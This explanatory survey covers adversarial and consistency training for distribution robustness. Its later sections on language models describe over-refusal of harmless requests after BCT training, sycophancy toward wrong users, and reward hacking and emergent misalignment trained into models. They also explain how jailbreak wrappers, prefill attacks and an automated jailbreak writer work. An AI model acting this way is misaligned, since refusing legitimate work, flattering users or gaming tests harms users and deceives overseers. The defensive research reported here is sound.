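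The evidence for ℓ∞ training is much weaker. Five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks had a larger gap on ImageNet-9, and six of the ten did on Waterbirds, which is about what chance would give. A mixed result is consistent with the theory, because the effect of ℓ∞ training should depend on the scale of the background features, but nobody had measured that scale in advance.

Moayeri and colleagues found further support for this by adding noise to either the object or the background and comparing how much accuracy fell. With ℓ2 training, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background as the perturbation limit grew, on a ten-class dataset and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With ℓ∞ training, this happened only on the ten-class dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of a wrong class, so the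 spurious features are in effect smaller.

They also tested the networks on two other datasets. ImageNet-C corrupts both object and background, and the ratio of accuracy on it to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was about the same for all the networks. ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, and its ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. That is consistent with those networks relying more on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, which could account for some of the drop.

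These findings probably differ from the gains on paintings and Stylized ImageNet, where adversarial training made networks rely less on texture, because small changes affect texture and background differently. A change of a few steps per pixel can disrupt a fine texture but cannot turn a lake into a forest. Adversarial training would then reduce reliance on texture, which helps when texture is misleading, but leave the background as one of the more robust features.

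A spurious feature can make a classifier more robust. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five of the classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a green one. ResNet-18s trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the link. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. High accuracy under attack on images like the training data therefore does not show that a network has learned the core features.

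### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) agrees that the trade-off is common but identifies conditions under which it reverses. It describes each feature by its separability m. For a feature that is a single number, m is the square of its mean divided by its noise variance. A feature that averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a noise variance of 1, has a separability of 4. The other quantity in the analysis is the bias, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

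For a linear classifier, they start from a formula for accuracy on examples where the features agree (plus) or disagree (minus):

accuracy = Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Here m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the spurious one, τ is the relative weight on the spurious feature, and Φ is the normal distribution function from the section on noise. Suppose m₁ is 1, m₂ is 4 and τ is 0.5. Accuracy is 98% when the features agree and 24% when they disagree, so it averages 61% on a test with equal numbers of each case. Halving τ raises the average to 73%, and setting τ to 0 raises it to 84%.

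Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the classifier and the attack keep changing together. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into two stages. They train one classifier on clean data and use it once to perturb the data, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. With moderately biased data, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of separabilities, but with highly biased data they did so only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

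One possible reason, based on the perturbation formulas, is that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks divide the perturbation differently between the core and spurious features. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so with weights of 1 and 0.2 it moves the core feature five times as far as the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attack moves both equally, so it can make a spurious feature unreliable even when the classifier gives it little weight. For example, if the core feature is ±2 and the spurious feature is ±0.5, shifting each by 1.2 toward the opposite sign reverses only the spurious feature's sign.

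This result adds the strength of the bias to the conditions that Moayeri and colleagues found, and could help explain why their ℓ∞-trained networks gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues confirmed it with standard adversarial training, but on synthetic data drawn from Gaussian distributions. Nobody knows how separable the core and spurious features are in photographs, so we cannot yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help on a particular dataset.

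### One perturbation for a whole domain

If ordinary attacks can damage core features, one remedy is to restrict the attack to the kind of change that separates domains. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with domain-wise adversarial training (DAT). It adds the same perturbation to every image in a training domain:

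min over θ of Σ over domains [ max over δ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

The average E is taken over one domain, and each domain has its own δ. For each batch from a domain, training takes one gradient step to make that domain's δ more damaging, then projects δ back inside the limit. It then adds δ to every image in the batch and updates the weights.

For small perturbations, standard adversarial training penalises the average length of the images' loss gradients, while DAT averages the gradients first and penalises the length of the result. For example, suppose 100 photographs taken on grass each have a gradient of length 1. If the classifier responds to the animal's outline, which covers different pixels in each photograph, the gradients point in unrelated directions and their average has a length of about 0.1. If it responds to the same patch of green every time, and the gradients point the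 same way, their average has a length of 1. Standard adversarial training penalises both classifiers equally, but DAT's penalty is about ten times as large for the classifier that uses the grass.

Xin and colleagues connect this penalty to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 method for finding features on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training domain. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 70% in another. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the label the feature indicates is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, so it is not the best choice in either. If a core feature always agrees with the label, the same classifier can be the best choice in both domains.

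The practical version of IRM multiplies the classifier's score by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each domain's loss with respect to w. For the classifier above, that slope is −0.14 in the first domain and +0.14 in the second, because scaling the score up slightly would lower the loss in the first domain and raise it in the second.

Xin and colleagues prove that the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of DAT's penalty, with weights that depend on the images themselves. Both methods average over a domain before measuring size, so differences between individual images can cancel. This similarity in form does not prove that DAT finds the features that IRM is designed to find.

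The main experiments used four datasets: Colored MNIST, NICO, PACS and TerraIncognita. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is a spurious clue to its label. NICO contains photographs of objects in different contexts, such as on grass. The table gives accuracy in new domains.

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
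| Standard adversarial | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

DAT's only large gain is on Colored MNIST, and it depends on choosing the settings with labelled data from the test domain, an "oracle" method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. When Xin and colleagues chose the settings on the training domains, DAT averaged 52.1% and plain training 52.0%. In the domain where the link between colour and label was reversed, DAT scored 10.2%, almost the same as the spurious rule in the two-feature example. Even with the oracle, it scored 47.5% there, worse than guessing between two classes.

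The gains on NICO and TerraIncognita are no larger than the variation between runs. The half-point gain on PACS is larger than that variation, but the figure for plain training comes from another paper. When Xin and colleagues ran plain training on PACS themselves, DAT was 1.4 points ahead with one way of choosing the settings and 0.6 behind with another. In a fuller test on six DomainBed datasets, DAT averaged 71.2%, plain training 70.9%, and CORAL, which does not use perturbations, 71.8%. DAT gained only 0.7 points, to 72.6%, in a test that swapped backgrounds as in ImageNet-9, the kind of shift that should suit it best.

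### Giving the perturbation a structure

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* takes the idea further by limiting the patterns a shared perturbation can have. Backgrounds such as grass and snow repeat themselves, so a simple pattern may be enough to imitate a change in them. The paper proposes two methods:

- MAT learns a small number of perturbations for each domain, usually 5 to 20, and adds a weighted average of them to every image.
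- LDAT learns one perturbation per domain and builds each colour channel by multiplying two thin matrices. For a channel of 224 by 224 pixels and a rank of 10, it has 4,480 numbers to adjust instead of 50,176.

The paper's theory considers a linear classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using both the animal and the background. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. When ordinary training stops after a finite time, the background's share in the score has a lower limit, which rises with the share of animals on their usual background. With a domain-wise perturbation, under certain conditions, the limit no longer always rises. This removes one known obstacle but does not prove that the classifier actually relies less on the background.

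The next table shows accuracy in new domains. Its Colored MNIST column covers a single, harder test domain, so its figures are lower than those of Xin and colleagues.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.7% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 28.1% |
| Standard adversarial | 81.5% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 69.7% | 29.1% |
| MAT | 82.3% | 64.5% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
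| LDAT | 82.6% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 52.5% |

MAT averages 8.3 points more than plain training, but Colored MNIST accounts for about 7.5 of those points. The settings for that dataset again came from the test domain, and MAT's result there varied by 8 points between runs. On the other four datasets, MAT gained 1 point on average and LDAT 0.4.

On NICO, where context is the spurious feature, standard adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and both structured methods avoided the loss. This is consistent with the idea that a separate perturbation for each image damages the object as well as its background. Shaping the perturbation by domain therefore seems to make adversarial training less likely to lower accuracy in new domains, but the evidence that it beats plain training by a useful margin is weak.

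### When an allowed change alters the label

A shared perturbation can also be too large. On NICO, DAT's accuracy fell from 72.6% with small limits on the perturbation's size to between 64.6% and 67.9% with the largest limits. Xin and colleagues attribute such losses to the perturbation damaging the core features.

Smoothing does harm in the two-feature example because the limit allows changes that alter the correct answer. Moving the core feature from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the label from +1 to −1, but the robust rule ignores this change because its size, 1, is within the limit of 1.2. Researchers call this excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer to two inputs that should have different ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described it in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Fundamental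 Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make it worse.

Standard tests of robust accuracy cannot detect this error, because they are scored as if every image in the perturbation set keeps the original label. A classifier that ignores a real change of label is therefore marked correct. The assumption holds for photographs with a limit of 8/255, but not for every limit in use. Yang and colleagues found two handwritten digits from different classes whose largest pixel difference was 0.737. With a limit of 0.4, an attacker could turn both into the same image, so no classifier can correctly label every allowed version of both.

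Consistency training also assumes that its transformations leave the correct label unchanged, which is why flips are unsuitable for digits. Removing colour makes photographs and sketches more alike, which helps a model classify animals, but it also removes the main difference between a ripe tomato and an unripe one.

### Changes that leave the outcome alone

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study what augmentation achieves when this assumption does hold and hidden causes affect both the input and the outcome. In one of their experiments, a camera records a small picture on a screen while a sensor measures the light from the picture. One hidden control sets two lamps, one shining on the camera and the other on the sensor. A model that predicts the sensor's reading from the camera image can learn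 to use the lamp's glow in the image, although that glow does not cause the reading.

The ideal remedy would be to set the input independently of the hidden cause in an experiment. Akbar and colleagues show that augmentation partly imitates such an experiment. If a transformation never affects the true outcome, the augmented data have the same distribution as data from an experiment that applied the transformation to the input.

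For a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, such augmentation provably never increases the error due to hidden causes. It reduces that error only if it changes the spurious features.

A small example shows both parts. Let the outcome be A + C, where A is the core feature and C is a hidden cause. A and C are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A second feature, B, is a copy of C with no effect of its own. The true effects of A and B are 1 and 0, but regression gives both a weight of 1. The table shows what happens when training adds random noise with a variance of 3 to different features. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the true effects.

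| Noise added to | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An unrelated feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Adding noise to B alone removes most of the error. Adding noise to both features violates the theorem's assumption, because changing A alters the outcome. This noise shrinks both weights equally, so the model still relies on B as much as on A. Adding noise to every pixel of an image is more like adding it to both features than to B alone.

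Akbar and colleagues also use worst-case changes. They add a second term to the loss that uses the random numbers controlling the augmentation, such as an angle of rotation. In the linear model, this is equivalent to training on the worst transformation in a set somewhat larger than the one sampled. In the example, giving the two terms equal weight would lower the weight on B from 0.25 to 0.14. Searching for the worst case therefore helps against spurious features if the search covers only changes that affect those features without changing the outcome.

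In experiments on Colored MNIST, training on images with small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position worked substantially better than plain training, and training on the worst-case changes worked better still. The same account could explain why augmentation that included random colour shifts helped on tumour images from a new hospital.

The main practical difficulty is knowing which features are spurious. Akbar and colleagues suggest that practitioners without this knowledge could use every augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged, hoping that some affect spurious features. They leave open what happens when an augmentation only approximately preserves the outcome, as strong image augmentations usually do.

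## Do the same ideas work for language models?

Adversarial training and consistency training both work on language models. Adversarial training shifts numbers inside the model, while consistency training adds text to the prompt. Training on altered prompts can make a model much harder to mislead with similar prompts, but results on other kinds of misleading prompts are mixed. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests or ignore correct advice.

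A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's brightness can go from 100 to 101, but a token can't be changed by a tiny amount, and replacing "cat" with "car" changes the meaning. Small perturbations are possible only after the model has converted each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. They can be applied to the embeddings or to the activations that the model's layers compute from them. A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any token, so no one could produce it by typing.

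Other changes to a text are large but leave the correct response the same. A wrapped prompt might put a one-line request inside a page of role-play. If the model then answers a harmful request that it would refuse in the clean prompt, the wrapping is called a jailbreak. A shorter addition, such as "I think the answer is A", can cause sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares answers to prompts that differ in the user's opinion. They also point out that some input changes should change the answer. For example, a model that learns a new fact should revise its answers to questions that depend on it. A loss that penalizes any difference between answers is therefore suitable only when the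 added text is irrelevant.

### Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied adversarial training and VAT to word embeddings. Unlike pixels, embeddings have no fixed range, so a model could make a perturbation of fixed size harmless by enlarging all its embeddings. If the embeddings of two words are 2 apart, a change of length 1 moves one of them halfway to the other. If every embedding becomes 100 times as long, the same change moves it only 0.5% of the way. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevented this by normalising the embeddings.

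*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) took several attack steps on the embeddings, as PGD does, and used the gradients from every step to update the weights. Like AdvProp for images, both methods aimed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. The BERT models that Yi and colleagues tested on new kinds of text were also trained on perturbed embeddings.

Later researchers used these perturbations to defend models against misuse. Latent adversarial training, from *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), perturbs the activations of a hidden layer:

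min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here h is the part of the network before that layer, and g is the part after it. The idea is that a small change to the activations can have the same effect as many different prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their models on kinds of failure they had not trained against.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. A separate loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. Gradient steps on embeddings take much less compute than a search over tokens, which has to try many replacements. In experiments, the trained models also became more resistant to text attacks, which they had not been trained on.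 The method doesn't guarantee this transfer, because a limit on embedding changes doesn't cover prompts that add tokens around the request.

### Matching answers or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). It applies the approach of UDA to prompts. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to give that same answer, token by token, to the wrapped prompt. The loss is

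−Σ ln p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

where y is the answer to the clean prompt, which stays fixed. Suppose the model answers "B" to a clean question, but gives "B" a probability of only 0.3 when the user suggests "A". The loss on that token is then 1.20. The method needs no correct answers, so if "B" is wrong, it teaches the model to stick to a wrong answer.

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of biasing cue. This reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same kind of cue, and by an average of 37% on kinds of cue not used in training.

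Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares internal activations instead of answers. It uses the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to at every token. The loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − h(θ₀, t, l, clean)‖²

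where h is the residual stream, θ the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training. The clean activations are a fixed target. If they are (1.0, 2.0) at some position and the wrapped ones are (1.5, 1.0), the squared distance is 0.25 + 1, or 1.25.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts with a wrong suggestion from the user, and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations in only one layer gave 65%, so the training loss covers every layer.

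ACT compares only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically. The restriction weakens ACT against wrappers that add text after the request, because the matching part can then be as short as one end-of-text token.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with its step-by-step thinking turned off. For the jailbreak experiments, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play and other disguises, then kept the cases where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

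The next table shows how often the trained models answered new requests. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests with jailbreaks, so lower figures are better. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher figures are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

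| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Models trained with BCT were far better protected than those trained with ACT, but they refused many more harmless requests on WildJailbreak. The two sets of harmless requests have only 86 and 105 prompts, so the difference between ACT and BCT on XSTest could be due to chance, but the 22-point difference on WildJailbreak is too large for that. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as BCT alone.

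The extra refusals are unsurprising, because every answer in BCT's training data was a refusal. A model that refused everything would fit that data well, just as a classifier that gives every input the same label has zero consistency loss. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. They also note that some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but produced smaller safety gains.

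The test scored jailbreaks from training and unfamiliar ones together, so it shows that BCT works on new requests, but not how much of the protection extends to new types of attack. How the methods compare also depends on the model. On the larger Gemma 2 27B, ACT reduced attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without lowering the answer rate on harmless requests.

The sycophancy test used new questions from a different source, but the same kind of cue, a wrong answer suggested by the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of these suggestions, and BCT raised this to 89.2% and ACT to 86.7%. The smaller Gemma 3 4B started lower, at 62.1%, and improved more, to 74.0% with BCT and 73.3% with ACT.

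Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its resistance to 81.4% and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 90.3% to 66.4%. This supports using a model's own current answers as targets. However, the advantage is not clear in the jailbreak results, where training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, preserved more helpfulness on WildJailbreak than BCT did.

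### Training on the model's own answers to wrapped prompts

BCT trains on a fixed set of answers to clean prompts. In use, the model continues from its own words, and once it has started to go along with a misleading prompt, it is in a situation that those answers never covered. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by letting the model answer the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores every token of that answer. The loss adds up

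ln p(token | wrapped prompt) − ln p₀(token | clean prompt)

where p is the current model's probability and p₀ the frozen copy's, both given the earlier tokens. Suppose the only possible answers are "C" and "D". The wrapped prompt leads the model to give "C" a probability of 0.8, but the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The difference is 2.08 when the model answers "C" and −1.50 when it answers "D", so it averages 1.36 over the model's own answers. This average is the KL divergence of the wrapped output from the clean one. If BCT draws its clean answers at random, its loss averages to the divergence in the other direction, plus a constant.

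Han and colleagues compared this on-policy version with BCT-style training on three problems, using three open models for each. On sycophancy, the models followed the user's wrong suggestion in 15.4% of cases without training, 11.2% after BCT-style training and 8.1% after on-policy training. The tests used new questions and many new phrasings, but the same kind of cue as in training.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. When the wrappers came from the same attack method as in training, both versions reduced attack success from about 35% to 4% or less. They then tried a new type of attack, training a separate model to write jailbreaks against each defended model and rewarding it for eliciting harmful answers. This attack succeeded on about 97% of requests against the untrained models, and on 1% or fewer against the on-policy ones. The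 paper's figures for BCT are inconsistent. The abstract reports an average defence rate of 87%, which implies 13% attack success, but the results section reports an average of 5%.

The final problem was safety awareness. For example, when a parent asks for a recipe, the model should warn that whole cherry tomatoes can choke a toddler. The frozen copy was given the relevant safety fact and the trained model was not, so training aimed to make the model recall useful information rather than ignore a misleading cue. The test covered different subject areas from training. On-policy training did better than training on fixed answers for two models and about equally well for the third.

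On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. After jailbreak training with BCT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. But the BCT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the damage. The on-policy method also takes more computation, because the model must generate new answers throughout training.

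### Other internal targets and new attack types

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets. Attention consistency training (AttCT) targets the attention weights, which add up to one and determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights for the clean and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the two prompts' activations in each layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. Its loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the activations, so it ignores their overall size.

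Both new methods reduced sycophancy more than BCT did on new examples of the same problem. BCT worked better when the problem arose in the reply. In a prefill attack, for instance, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help. Training with BCT on such attacks reduced their effect to zero. The three methods that match internal activations or attention did not provide a usable training signal, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so words in the reply cannot change its activations on the earlier prompt.

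BCT also stopped a model from adopting the identity of harmful people described in its prompt. Training used facts about one person, and the test used the same attack but included 43 other people.

Gautam and colleagues then tested models on attack types and problems that were not in training. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower figures are better in every column. The sycophancy figure is relative to the untrained model. The distress score, from 0 to 10, measures how upset the model's replies sound after repeated rejection by the user.

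| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Distress | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection, with BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, even though the data contained no sycophancy prompts. But training on repeated rejection raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. If so, training on one problem should also help with another that calls for the same behaviour, but worsen one that calls for the opposite behaviour.

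Jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreak success in this test, whereas BCT had a large effect on Gemini. The table covers one model and one training method per problem, so its individual figures may not hold for other models.

### When the user is right

The sycophancy tests above used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored all suggestions would do well on them. Ignoring all suggestions would be a form of excessive invariance, and it would make the model less useful when the user is right.

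Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). RMCT uses reinforcement learning to train the model to choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with the suggestion placed before the question.

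All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions on new questions, but they reduced how often the models followed correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the method.

The training objective explains much of this result. Whether a suggestion is right or wrong, ignoring it gives the lowest possible loss, and 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong. Even when the suggestion was right, BCT's target often disagreed with it, because the target is the model's own clean answer. This happened in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma. Using the correct answers as targets did not solve the problem, because correct suggestions kept more of their influence but the models also followed more wrong ones.

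Protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. ACT removed 82% of harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them, on prompts where the untrained Llama model followed suggestions at similar rates in both positions. Varying the suggestion's position in BCT's training data helped with suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for those at the start.

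The methods also protected less against five kinds of cue that were absent from training, such as example questions with wrong answers. RMCT generalized best to these cues, while BCT hardly reduced their effect on Llama. But most of RMCT's advantage on Gemma came from a tendency to answer "D", which makes a model seem resistant to suggestions of other letters.

As with augmented images, some of the benefit came from something other than the consistency objective. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own clean answers without adding any suggestions, its tendency to follow the trained cue fell by two-thirds as much as it did with BCT. The same control made Llama follow suggestions more.

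Gupta and colleagues also found that training had not removed the mechanism behind the problem. They identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The training seems to weaken the suggestion's effect without teaching the model to judge whether the suggestion is right.

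These results come from small models that answered with a single letter, whereas Chua and colleagues designed BCT for models that write out their reasoning. Gupta and colleagues also point to an alternative, training with suggestions that are right half the time and rewarding the model only for correct answers. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

### When the clean answer is the problem

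Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on clean prompts to altered ones, so it can spread bad behaviour. This resembles confirmation bias in FixMatch, where a network trains on its own wrong labels. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only prompts whose clean versions the model handled safely.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when the clean behaviour is already bad. They deliberately trained faults into open models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The faults included reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) and emergent misalignment (behaving badly more widely after training on one narrow kind of bad advice). The table shows how ACT and BCT changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points averaged over 20 runs.

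| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a spurious word | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, but ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT's average increase in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the supposedly clean answers were often sycophantic too, whereas Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered clean prompts well.

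Consistency training may reinforce faults that stay the same across prompts and suppress those that vary. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in versions already trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The risk therefore seems greatest when consistency training comes before instruction and preference training.

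These experiments tested the same faults the researchers had trained into the models, so they do not show whether protection extends to new attack types. The spurious-word test comes closest to a new domain. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which the word "ambiance" appeared with certain ratings, and the test reversed that link. BCT reduced reliance on the word in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in 6, but neither result differs reliably from chance.
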